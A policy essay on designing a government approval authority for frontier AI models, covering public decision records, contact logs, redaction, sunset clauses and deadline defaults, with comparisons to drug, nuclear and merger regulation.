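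An AI law should require publication and pay for the staff to do it. If the agency's head can choose what to publish, a captured head could publish refusals that embarrass an enemy and keep a friend's refusals confidential.

European law leaves less to the regulator's discretion. The European Medicines Agency must publish an assessment report on every medicine it recommends, with commercial secrets removed, and its reasons for every refusal. It also publishes its assessment when a company withdraws an application. Committee members who disagree with the majority can attach a signed statement.

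In December 2021, six months after the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, the European Medicines Agency's committee recommended refusing it. The committee said nobody had established that removing amyloid plaques helped patients. Biogen withdrew its European application in April 2022. Because both regulators' reasons are public, anyone can compare how they assessed the same trials.

### Reactor files and meeting logs

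Like an AI approval authority, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission holds files that could help an attacker. Its large online public library, ADAMS, contains reactor applications, the agency's questions, the companies' answers and the staff's safety evaluations. Employees who disagree with a decision can file a formal objection and ask the agency to publish it. The commission withholds trade secrets and details of plant security, but participants in a licensing hearing can see some of the security information after a background check. In October 2004 the commission closed the library to the public while it searched for documents that might help terrorists, then restored access gradually.

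Since 1993, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) has had to disclose its meetings with outsiders about rules it is reviewing. Its log lists the date, the people who came and the documents they brought, but not what they said.

The Center for Progressive Reform used this log to study the decade to June 2011 and found that about 65 percent of the outside participants represented industry, roughly five times as many as represented public interest groups. Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee (2015) found that rules were more likely to change during OIRA's review when only business groups had lobbied. Researchers could not have looked for this correlation without the log. It does not prove that lobbying caused the changes, because businesses may lobby hardest on rules that need fixing.

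OIRA's log covers only contacts with people outside the executive branch, so it omits pressure from the president's staff. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a federal appeals court allowed the EPA to leave a meeting with President Carter out of its docket for a rule on power plants. The law is stricter when an agency must decide a case on the record of a formal hearing. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), another appeals court held that the president and his staff may not privately lobby the officials who decide such a case. Congress could require such hearings for AI approvals, but after *Slaughter* a president would probably argue that Congress can't stop him from talking to his own subordinates.

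When an agency keeps no public log of its contacts, outsiders have to find the information themselves. E&E News used the Freedom of Information Act to get calendars and emails from the EPA's air office. Reilly and Bogardus (2020) reported in *Emails reveal industry's revolving door at air office* that these records revealed a pattern of political appointees catering to past or future employers. The article appeared in October 2020, three months before the administration that appointed them left office.

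### Who takes part in an open process

An open process can still be one-sided. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the EPA issued from 1994 to 2009. They counted the contacts recorded in the EPA's dockets and had law students classify the changes the agency made after receiving comments.

| Average per rule | Industry | Public interest groups |
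|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |

Industry sent 81 percent of the formal comments and took part in every rule, while public interest groups took part in fewer than half. The EPA then made about 13 significant changes per rule, and 83 percent of them weakened the rule.

One reason is that an agency has to take a detailed technical comment seriously in case the commenter sues, so those who can afford to send more comments can win more changes. In the study, rules that drew more industry comments also had more changes that weakened them, with a correlation of 0.56. Wagner reports in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* that courts reviewed only 8 percent of these rules, so the threat of a lawsuit may have been enough to win changes.

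None of this proves capture. Some of the students' classifications were unreliable, and the method couldn't separate large changes from small ones. The EPA may have proposed stricter rules than it wanted because it expected pressure, and many of industry's corrections may have been right. The agency also needed the companies to explain how their plants worked.

The pattern extends beyond air pollution. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Wagner and colleagues report that business interests sent over 57 percent of the comments and public interest groups sent 6 percent. The Yackees found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that their influence grew with their share of the comments.

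A general rule about how to test frontier models would probably attract the same kind of lopsided comments. Comments on a decision about one model might be more balanced because rivals could object. But a developer and the agency's testers may talk for months before the developer applies, and by then they may have settled which tests count. The contact log should therefore begin with the first conversation about a model.

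The EPA logged many of its early contacts although no law required it to, but a captured agency wouldn't volunteer such records. The FCC makes the visitor responsible for disclosure. For most pending matters, anyone who meets its officials privately must file a summary within two business days. An AI authority could require both sides to file, so that an omission by one would show up as a mismatch.

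### When scrutiny makes reviewers conform

Publishing what each reviewer decided could make the decisions worse. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Andrea Prat, 2005) models an expert who wants to look competent. If observers see only what the expert did, he may ignore his own evidence and do what they expect a competent person to do. He has a reason to get the decision right if they can see how it turned out.

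An example much simpler than Prat's model shows the effect. Suppose 70 percent of models are safe. Half of all reviewers are excellent and always right, and the rest are right 80 percent of the time. Reviewers don't know which group they belong to. Excellent reviewers call 30 percent of models unsafe. The others call 38 percent unsafe, because they mistake more safe models for unsafe ones than the reverse. If the public sees only the verdict and assumes that reviewers report honestly, a reviewer who says "unsafe" has a 44 percent chance of being excellent, and one who says "safe" has a 53 percent chance.

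Suppose a reviewer's tests suggest that a model is unsafe, with a 79 percent chance that it is, but calling it safe would be better for his reputation. If the public later learns the truth, however, a correct verdict raises the chance that he is excellent to 56 percent and a wrong one lowers it to zero. His expected reputation is then 44 percent if he reports honestly and only 11 percent if he doesn't.

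The Federal Reserve provides some evidence on how large this problem is. In 1993 members of its interest-rate committee learned that the staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the central bank agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Prat (2018) compared the committee's discussions before and after 1993. They found signs of more conformity but also better preparation, and concluded that the benefit probably outweighed the harm.

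It is hard to learn how an AI approval decision turned out, because no one sees what a blocked model would have done, and a dangerous model may do no harm for years. The agency could publish how often its reviewers caught the planted flaws suggested earlier, and retest old models as its methods improve. It could also have reviewers record their conclusions before they learn what the agency's head or their colleagues think, and publish those conclusions only after the decision.

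### How much to keep secret

An AI approver has good reasons to withhold some information. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same. Publishing the test questions would let a developer train its next model to answer them. A developer also has a legitimate interest in keeping its training methods secret from rivals, and the government may need to protect an intelligence source.

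The agency can still justify a block without revealing these details. It could say that a model completed 14 of 20 attacks on simulated power-grid software when the limit was five, and that the developer's safeguards didn't prevent them. If naming the software would help attackers, the agency could withhold the name until the manufacturer fixes the flaw. When officials give no reasons, as with the June 2026 order against Fable 5, the public can't tell a security decision from a political one.

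Trade secrets are a weaker reason for secrecy in AI than in medicine. The unnamed drug company complained in its petition that one refusal letter had given competitors a "roadmap" to approval. In AI, the public gains if such a roadmap helps a rival laboratory build a safer model. But information that shows the rival which dangers the tests miss does harm, so it belongs in the sealed part of the file.

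### What current AI rules and proposals disclose

California's SB 53 and most of Anthropic's framework put their duties on developers. The White House's voluntary review is much less open. The June order made its process for measuring cyber capabilities classified, and in late July the exact review process and the definition of a frontier model were still unclear, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). The Cato Institute complained in October that officials could still block a model without publishing their reasons or meeting any set threshold.

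| | White House review | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | No one, as far as is publicly known | Developers | Developers and outside evaluators |
| What they publish | No required report | Safety plan and a report on each new model | Safety plan, reports on major new models, a risk report every six months and the evaluator's review |
| Who redacts | Government controls classified material | Developer, which must describe and justify redactions where possible and keep the originals for five years | Developer, which must note the nature of each redaction |
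| Who checks redactions | No known outside check | No routine outside check | Outside evaluator |
| Serious incidents | Outside the review | Confidential report to the state | Confidential report to the agency |

SB 53 and Anthropic's framework generally give developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and both exempt the reports from public-records laws. Confidentiality may make developers more candid and keeps attackers from learning about unfixed flaws. But it also lets a captured agency hide a report about a favored company. From 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming the developers. The public may learn from the summary that incidents are becoming more common, but not that the state is ignoring one company's incidents.

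An agency could reduce this problem by publishing a short notice of each incident as soon as it was safe. The notice would give the developer's name, the type of danger, the date of the report and the agency's response.

Anthropic proposes a good test for redactions in a risk report. A reader of the public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach much the same conclusion about the risk as someone with all the information. A developer could fail this test without the public knowing, so somebody has to compare the public version with the full report.

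OpenAI's blueprint would let developers redact proprietary information, trade secrets and security details. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, considers these categories broad enough to cover almost anything. The blueprint's yearly audit would test whether a developer followed its own plan, not whether it had redacted too much. Khan wants developers to give a regulator a complete, confidential copy, and wants someone to settle disputes over redactions, a role the blueprint lacks.

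### A model docket entry

An AI approver could use the same format for every approval, block and withdrawal:

| Part of the entry | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Result, standard, test scores, reasons, comparison with similar models, and names of the deciding officials | Everyone |
| Technical annex | Full test records, ways past the safeguards, trade secrets and classified evidence | Authorized officials, judges and a cleared outsider |
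| Contact log | Date, participants and subject of every meeting, call or message about the model, including those with politicians | Everyone, with sensitive details removed |
| Dissents | Signed statements by reviewers who disagree | Everyone, with sensitive details moved to the annex |
| Redaction report | The outsider's opinion on whether the public version is fair and which redactions are unnecessary | Everyone |

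The agency would publish everything except the annex before an approved model was released or, if it blocked a model, on the day of the order. In an emergency, it could publish a one-page decision immediately and the rest within a week. A developer could have two days to object to the publication of a trade secret, but an objection would hold back only the disputed passage.

Redaction would take much less work than it does at the FDA. If one specialist needed two weeks per file, 20 decisions a year would take 40 weeks.

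Reviewers who sign dissents take a risk, since federal officials may now have little protection from dismissal. A reviewer who feared retaliation could sign only the sealed copy, and the public version would give the reviewer's field instead of a name. Readers could still learn, for example, that two of the three cyber specialists had opposed an approval.

The cleared outsider needs more independence than anyone else in this arrangement. A captured agency head allowed to choose that person would pick someone who approved every redaction. Federal courts could instead appoint the outsider from a list of experts with security clearances. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, already appoints cleared outsiders to argue in some of its cases.

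A president could still remove a troublesome outsider by revoking their security clearance, as Trump revoked those of several lawyers and former officials in 2025. The law could therefore let the outsider send a disputed passage to a federal judge before publication. Judges don't need clearances to read classified evidence, so the president couldn't exclude them by revoking one.

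## Sunset clauses and periodic reauthorization

A public record can show that someone has captured an approver, but Congress may still need to pass a new law to end the approver's power, and the president can veto that law. Justice Gorsuch raised this problem in *Slaughter*. A sunset clause avoids it by ending an agency or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This gives Congress strong leverage over an approver that the president controls. It also lets the AI industry get rid of a strict approver if Congress does nothing before that date.

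### Who has to pass a law

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) points out that the only formal difference between permanent and temporary laws is what happens when nobody acts. An expiry date means that supporters of a captured regime have to pass a law to keep it, whereas otherwise its opponents have to pass one to end it. The First Congress debated this when James Madison proposed an expiry date for a tax on imports. Some members thought the date was unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the tax, but Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block the repeal. Congress adopted Madison's proposal.

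Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have an independent 60 percent chance of wanting to keep an AI approver as it is. If the law is permanent, the approver survives unless all three want to end it, so its chance of survival is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent (ignoring veto overrides). If the law expires unless renewed, the approver survives only if all three want to keep it, so its chance is 0.6³, or about 22 percent. In practice the gap would be smaller, because the three would bargain over changes.

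An expiry date also makes a favor in the law less valuable. Suppose a lax testing requirement is worth *v* a year to the industry, and a dollar next year is worth *δ* dollars today. By Gersen's formula, a permanent requirement is worth

*v* / (1 − *δ*),

while one that ends after three years is worth *v*(1 + *δ* + *δ*²). If *δ* is 0.9, these come to 10*v* and 2.71*v*, so the industry should be willing to spend much less on getting the temporary one. But if it expects a 90 percent chance of renewal every three years, the value rises to almost 8*v*. Routine renewal removes most of the protection.

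Gersen also warns that politicians might gain more from a series of short deals than from a single long one. For example, a senator could raise money from the AI industry before every renewal.

### An agency, a power, a rule or one approval

The effect of an expiry date depends on what expires:

| What expires | If nobody acts | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | The reviewers leave | Developers need nobody's permission, or still need it and can't get it |
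| One power, such as withdrawing models | The agency keeps testing but can't act on the results | Industry waits for the date |
| A rule, such as the passing score on a test | The agency writes a new rule or judges case by case | A vague standard leaves room for favoritism |
| A single approval | The developer has to withdraw the model | The agency gains a threat it can repeat |

There is a good case for time limits on individual approvals, because testers may learn how to find a danger only after a model's release. The EU has traditionally approved medicines for five years at first, and usually indefinitely after one renewal.

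For AI, however, expiring approvals would make informal pressure more effective. In the earlier example, a company with four decisions ahead would lose an expected $100 million by refusing an official's request. If each of those approvals also needed two renewals, and losing a renewal cost as much as losing an approval, the company would face 12 decisions and an expected loss of $300 million. It would give in to much larger demands. An agency can avoid this by reopening an approval only when it has new evidence about the model.

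A short time limit on an order that blocks a model protects the developer, because the official has to justify the order again or let it end.

### What happened in the states

Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, with support from the citizens' group Common Cause. In a 1990 survey, the political scientist Richard Kearney counted 36 states that had adopted such laws, about a third of which had since repealed or suspended them. Gersen explains that the reviews took a lot of work from agencies and legislative committees, while the benefits seemed small or uncertain. Congress debated a general sunset law but never passed one.

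Texas kept its system, which dates from 1977. Most state agencies have an expiry date, usually set 12 years ahead. Before that date, a commission of ten legislators and two members of the public, which has its own staff, reviews the agency, and the legislature then votes on whether to continue it. After several hundred reviews, Texas has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and closed about 50 more by moving their work elsewhere.

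Most agencies survived their Texas sunset reviews, often with changes to their governing laws. The sunset commission routinely recommends putting members of the public on licensing boards and keeping industry lobbyists off them. The reviews mainly repair agencies, so they are better suited to correcting weak capture than strong capture.

In Texas, an unrelated dispute has also threatened an agency's survival. In 2017 Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state Senate, held up a bill to keep the Texas Medical Board from expiring so that he could force a special session on property taxes and on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and the legislature saved the board. Two years later, lawmakers failed to agree on the future of the state plumbing board, and the governor kept it open with emergency powers he had gained after a hurricane.

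Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a recent statistical study, is more favorable to state sunset laws than their early reputation would suggest. It reports that expiry dates for agencies had the most consistent benefits, though these varied a lot between states, and that expiry dates for rules helped only when legislators reviewed the rules seriously and rules lapsed unless renewed. Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, a policy group that favors lighter regulation. The states that kept their sunset laws may also have been better governed anyway.

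The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes how a legislature can also use these reviews, with their threat of expiry, to gain influence over an agency that would otherwise follow the governor. Congress has needed this influence more since *Slaughter*.

Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting legislation* that sunset clauses lack the benefits their supporters claim and harm the political process. She finds that renewal dates don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, although supporters say these dates give lawmakers a chance to use what they have learned.

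### A law that both parties let die

After the Watergate scandal, Congress passed a law in 1978 that let judges appoint an independent counsel to investigate senior officials. The attorney general could remove the counsel only for good cause. The law was set to expire after five years. Congress renewed it twice, let it lapse in 1992 and revived it in 1994.

The independent counsel law expired for good on June 30, 1999. By then Republicans resented Lawrence Walsh's long investigation of the Iran-Contra affair under President Reagan, and Democrats resented Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton. Starr himself advised Congress not to renew the law. Because it had a sunset clause, its opponents could end it without a majority for repeal or the signature of a president under investigation.

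The expiry of the independent counsel law is probably the best federal example of a sunset clause working as intended. Both parties had seen how the law worked and decided they didn't want it. But its expiry also removed a prosecutor whom the president couldn't easily control. The special counsels who replaced independent counsels work under Justice Department regulations, which the department can rewrite.

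The law let existing investigations continue after it expired, and one went on until 2006. An AI law would need a similar provision for reviews under way when it expires.

### A program that ended by accident

From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists, who might steal their chemicals or blow them up. By 2023 the program, called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, covered about 3,200 plants. That July, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it.

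Shortly before its August break, the Senate tried to pass the extension without a formal vote, which any senator can prevent. Rand Paul objected, saying Congress should first examine whether the program duplicated other rules. Senate leaders could have scheduled a vote anyway, but they didn't want to take the time. The program expired on July 28, and Congress hadn't revived it two years later.

Paul's question was reasonable, but the Senate never answered it. Inspectors lost the power to enter plants without an invitation, and companies could no longer use the program to check workers against the government's list of suspected terrorists. Nobody had to show that the inspections were useless. If an AI approval regime also needed periodic renewal, a company that wanted to end it would need only one senator determined to block the renewal and a Senate schedule with little time for a vote.

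### A regular seat for the drug industry

The drug user fee program has the opposite problem. Congress can hardly let it end, because a lapse would cost the FDA's human drugs program most of its income and force the agency to plan layoffs. Congress has renewed the program every five years since 1992. In 2022, President Biden signed the renewal on the last possible day. The current law expires in September 2027.

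Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate with the drug industry and meet separately with patients' and consumers' groups, which don't pay the fees and have less to bargain with. Congress then receives a finished agreement and has little time to change it. An expiry date meant to give legislators control therefore also gives the industry a regular chance to bargain over how the agency treats it. The earlier evidence on review deadlines suggests that the details of these agreements matter.

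Other groups can use the renewal date to win changes too. In 2004 Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Reformers used the 2007 renewal to give the FDA more power to demand safety studies after approval. The same law required the agency to publish its files on new drugs.

### Political capture and industry capture pull apart

Suppose a president uses the AI approval authority to reward friendly laboratories and punish critics. If the law creating the authority is permanent, Congress needs two thirds of both houses to repeal or amend it over his veto. If the law has an expiry date, either house can end the abuse by refusing to renew it. Either house could also offer renewal in exchange for changes, such as publication of the authority's contacts with the White House.

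If legislators refuse to renew the approver's authority, they also end the protection it provides against dangerous models. They may therefore hesitate to threaten non-renewal, especially if they think the approver treats some laboratories unfairly but is right to fear the next generation of models.

If the industry wants no approval authority, it can delay renewal in one house of the legislature until the authority expires, which is easier than persuading the public that the tests are useless. Large laboratories that favor the authority because it keeps out smaller rivals can instead support renewal in exchange for easier tests, much as drug companies ask for faster reviews. Short terms help both strategies because renewal comes up sooner.

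A president may be able to keep controls in place after the law behind them expires. When the main export control law lapsed in 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency and continued the controls under another law. His successors did the same until 2018, when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which Commerce later used against Fable 5. That act has no expiry date. If a new, narrower AI law expired while the export law remained in force, the president would still have the broader power.

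### Expiry dates in three American bills

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials such as code and model weights on request. Anyone who released an advanced system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. Developers wouldn't have to pass the tests, so the bill wouldn't create a full approval regime.

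The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of the bill's passage and update it every year, which would give legislators evidence long before the program expired. But the ban on releasing a system without taking part in the program has no expiry clause of its own. If the program ended, developers could no longer take part, and the bill leaves unclear whether the ban would still apply. A court would probably not read it as a ban on every advanced system, but Congress should settle the question in the text.

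Three separate clauses in the U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft of the Great American AI Act set three-year limits on CAISI's legal basis, the system of licensed outside verifiers, and the ban on state laws about model development. If Congress did nothing, the states would regain their powers when the federal checks ended. That is a sensible fallback, and it gives companies that dislike state laws a reason to negotiate. But these clauses don't link the three provisions, so Congress could renew the ban on state laws and let the verifier system expire.

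The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date for its main provisions, including its limits on state laws. It relies instead on reviews and short-lived emergency orders. The Commerce official in charge of AI security would review the rules for developers' safety plans at least once a year. Every two years, that official would also review the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers the law covers.

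Under the U.S. House text, the official could raise those thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the official couldn't extend the law to cover it. But an official who wanted to help a friendly developer could try to raise a threshold just enough to exempt that developer.

The emergency orders have better limits. A provisional order against a model would last no more than 45 days, and the Secretary of Commerce couldn't issue another like it unless the facts had materially changed. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed for up to 90 more at a time, but only with a new written finding based on current facts. The Secretary could therefore block a model for up to 135 days before having to justify the block again. Until a final order followed, the developer could challenge a provisional order in court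 only on constitutional grounds.

| | Risk Evaluation Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing body | Program ends after 7 years | CAISI's legal basis ends after 3 years | No expiry |
| Outside verifiers | No licensing system | End after 3 years | No expiry |
| Limits on state laws | None | End after 3 years | No expiry |
| Emergency orders | None | None in these provisions | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |

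The FRONTIER Act does not limit the number of renewals, and the same Secretary makes each new finding. Presidents must also renew national emergencies every year to keep them in force, and renewal has become routine. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. A captured Secretary could likewise keep renewing an order against an enemy's model, though the developer could challenge each renewal in court. The Secretary could also let an order against a friend's model lapse even if the model were dangerous.

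### How long the term should be

AI changes quickly, which seems to call for a short authorization term, but the term also has to be long enough for the approver to make enough decisions for anyone to judge it. Suppose the approver needs a year to hire staff and write its tests, and Congress needs the last year for a review. If developers submit 20 models a year, a three-year term leaves 20 decisions to examine and a seven-year term leaves 100.

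The difference matters a great deal for detecting favoritism. In the earlier example of a captured approver, ten models from the president's friends and ten from enemies were too few to rule out chance. With 50 from each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the friends' favor only about once in 2,000 times.

However, seven years is too long to keep a technical threshold fixed. The Risk Evaluation Act covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a law approving it. Otherwise, the old threshold would remain for the whole term, during which a laboratory that released four models a year would release 28.

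The agency could have a term of about seven years, and its technical rules could expire every year or two. If the agency misses the deadline to renew or replace a rule, the old one should stay in force for a few months, because otherwise the agency would have to judge models case by case.

### A review that Congress can't skip

In *Federalist* No. 26, Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would force Congress to reconsider and debate the army regularly and let the opposition warn the public. Gersen notes, however, that renewal debates may get less attention than the original law did. The Senate never debated renewing the chemical program.

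An AI law should require an outside review at least a year before it expires. The Government Accountability Office could do it, since the president can't fire its head. Reviewers would need the full decision files and the results of any tests with planted flaws. They could then report how often the approver missed a known danger and whether it treated similar models alike. A commission of legislators on the Texas model would have more influence over the reauthorization vote, but AI companies could lobby and donate to its members.

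Giving each power its own expiry date would prevent one missed deadline from ending them all. Suppose each renewal has a 10 percent chance of failing by accident. If a single bill renews three powers, there is a 10 percent chance of losing all three. With three independent renewals, that chance falls to 0.1 percent, but the chance of losing at least one rises to 27 percent. Separate renewals would also let the industry concentrate on opposing the power it liked least. The law could reduce that risk by linking powers that belong together, so that limits on state laws, for example, would end whenever outside verification did.

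### If the legislature does nothing

The fallback rule affects bargaining well before the sunset date. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends less on the temporary policy than on whether key legislators can accept the permanent law that would apply without it. If a lapse would let laboratories release anything, a laboratory that dislikes the approver will want Congress to do nothing. If a lapse would bring back strict state laws, the same laboratory may ask for renewal. If it would stop all new releases across the industry, a faction in one house could threaten to block renewal unless its demands were met.

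A compromise would keep existing approvals valid after a lapse and let the approver continue for one more year with only its most urgent power, which is to block models in which an outside evaluator had found a significant catastrophic risk. An accidental lapse would do less harm, and a politically captured approver would still lose most of its leverage. The extension should happen only once, because otherwise the president's allies could keep the approver going indefinitely by blocking every reauthorization vote.

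Congress could also make a vote hard to avoid. In 1979, Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a schedule for reviewing groups of federal agencies. The president would send Congress recommendations, and if the responsible committees didn't act within a year, the recommendations would go to the floor of each house for a priority vote. Such a rule would have helped the chemical program, which had overwhelming support in the House. Either house could still avoid the vote by changing its own procedures, but it would have to do so openly.

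## How the safeguards work together and what they cost in delay

An approver, like Congress, can let a deadline pass. Its staff may be overworked, a developer may have buried them in documents, or its head may prefer not to sign anything. Obstruction and understaffing then favor the developer if the default rule treats silence as approval, or whoever wants the model blocked if it treats silence as refusal.

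Whom a second approver helps also depends on the default. If two approvers must both agree and each has an independent 10 percent chance of missing the deadline, at least one will be late 19 percent of the time. If a late answer counts as a refusal, lateness alone holds back about 19 in 100 models, and a faction can disguise a deliberate block as lateness. If any unfinished review lets the developer release the model, those same 19 can go out, including some that the punctual approver objected to. A more careful rule would treat silence as consent from the late approver only, so the other's objection would still count. A model would then escape both reviews only 1 percent of the time.

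### Merger notices and drug applications

Since 1976, American law has required companies planning a large merger to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. If neither agency has gone to court by then, the companies may merge without either agency's approval. An agency that needs longer can demand more documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have supplied them, so they can't use up the waiting period by withholding evidence. Serious investigations often take close to a year.

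Drug law has had the opposite default since 1962, when Congress ended the automatic approvals that Frances Kelsey had to work around in the thalidomide case. A new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it, even if the review runs late.

Each default suits its product fairly well. Most mergers raise no serious concern, and a court can sometimes undo a bad one. Most drugs that companies test on people never prove good enough to sell, and if a drug poisons patients, nobody can reverse that.

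A small update to a frontier model that has already passed review is probably well below the 10 percent cutoff in the earlier example, even if the update's own review is unfinished. A new frontier model that did badly in its first week of tests is probably above the cutoff. If the authority doesn't decide in time, a law could approve the update by default but block the new model.

### OpenAI's deadline

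OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment for it. CAISI would recommend precautions. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its own response. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff, equipment or anything else, the developer could release the model without penalty.

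Because CAISI couldn't block a model anyway, the public would lose only a warning if it missed a deadline. The rule also protects developers from an official who stalls. But Khan objects that the rule would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. She would prefer a time-limited extension, or funding that keeps pace with the number of evaluations. Funding may not solve the problem quickly, though, because she expects CAISI to be short mainly of experts, whom the laboratories can pay more.

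Developers could also choose when to submit. Suppose they submit 20 models a year, two of them unsafe, and CAISI finishes 16 reviews. If reviews run late at random, the four unreviewed models include an unsafe one less than half the time. But if the developers of the unsafe models wait for a busy month to submit, both models could go unreviewed.

The same default would do more harm in a bill that gives the evaluator real power. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model without doing so if the government didn't finish in time. A president who wanted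 to help a friendly laboratory would only need the NSA to miss the deadline, and no official would have to sign or justify a bad approval.

An extension like the one Khan suggests would remove that shortcut, but it would cost the developer money. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost $200 million, or about $67 million a month. If an extra month of testing would catch 80 percent of unsafe models, and an unsafe model does $1 billion of harm on average, the extension prevents more harm than it costs when the model has more than about an 8 percent chance of being unsafe. The calculation leaves out users' losses from waiting, which would raise that threshold, and rival laboratories' gains, which would lower it.

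### Months of review and weeks in the lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model kept its place for a median of about seven weeks. Measured against that, most existing approval systems are very slow:

| Review | Time | Seven-week leads |
|---|---|---|
| First waiting period for a merger | 30 days | 0.6 |
| American AI Security Act, with the extension | 60 days | 1.2 |
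| FDA goal for a new drug, priority review | 8 months | 5 |
| FDA goal for a new drug, standard review | 12 months | 7 |
| Trump's limit for new reactors | 18 months | 11 |
| License for two reactors at Vogtle, Georgia (2008–2012) | 46 months | 29 |

The comparison overstates the damage in one respect. If every laboratory waits 60 days, they still release their models in the same order, and the leader keeps its lead. Users get each model two months later, and only laboratories outside the regime gain an advantage.

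Unequal delay is much worse. If the NSA extended the review of one company's model but not its rivals', the extra 30 days would use up about three fifths of a typical lead. A law should therefore require a written reason for each extension and a public list of them.

Running the safeguards one after another would also use up the time. Two 30-day reviews, two weeks for an advisory board and two weeks to redact the file add up to 88 days, nearly twice the lead. If both approvers test at once, and the board and the redactor work on results as they arrive, the process might take 40 days.

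### Late approval and late recall

People who wait for a useful product can suffer as much as people who get a dangerous one. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster drug reviews under the 1992 fee law saved patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most about 56,000 years. These figures come from a model, but they illustrate how an agency can kill people by being slow. The people who die this way can rarely be identified.

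Late approval of AI models does the clearest harm in cybersecurity, because a model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, repeats the idea of a "defenders window", a limited time when defenders can use frontier AI before the same abilities become common among attackers. Lehane runs global affairs at OpenAI, which profits from quick releases. Still, when the White House opposed wider access to Mythos in April, roughly 70 organizations that might have used it to fix their systems had to wait.

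Delaying a recall can also do harm. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that about 15 more crashes could follow over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the aircraft. The agency reminded pilots how to respond but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019.

Recalling an AI system may come too late even when officials act within days. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) compares AI supervision with bank supervision and notes that AI capabilities advance over weeks or quarters instead of years. A central bank can still lend to failing banks after its rules have failed, but no one has a comparable remedy once a misaligned AI system has spread. This is a reason to put more effort into the review before release, and to choose the tests, officials and technical controls for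 a recall in advance.

### Three cases and four designs

The safeguards are easier to compare using three cases. In the first, a laboratory friendly with the president submits an unsafe model. In the second, a laboratory he dislikes submits a safe one. In the third, which doesn't involve politics, officials learn that a model already in use is helping people attack hospitals.

This section compares how four designs would handle these cases. The first has a single director whom the president can fire. The second has two agencies under the same president, and both must agree to any release or recall. The third adds a state or foreign regulator that the president doesn't control, with power over its own market. The fourth has one agency that must persuade a court before it can stop a model, and must publish reasons for every decision, including a decision not to sue. The outcomes below are inferred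 from the evidence on each safeguard, not measured.

| Design | Friend's unsafe model | Critic's safe model | Urgent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single director | Released | Blocked, perhaps until it is obsolete | Within hours |
| Two agencies, one president | Probably released, though a refusal to sign may expose the pressure | Blocked | Hours if both agree, days if they don't |
| Federal approver and independent regulator | Released in one market, perhaps stopped in the other | Blocked in one market, perhaps sold in the other | Within hours, and one regulator can act if the other hesitates |
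| Agency that must sue and publish | Released, with reasons that others can attack | Stays on sale while the agency tries to prove its case | Hours or days, depending on the judge |

No design reliably stops the friend's model. The independent regulator has the best chance, and the grounding of the 737 MAX suggests how it would work. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, the European Union a day later, and the FAA the day after that. But foreign regulators face political pressures of their own. China was in a long trade dispute with the United States, and its airlines didn't carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA cleared it.

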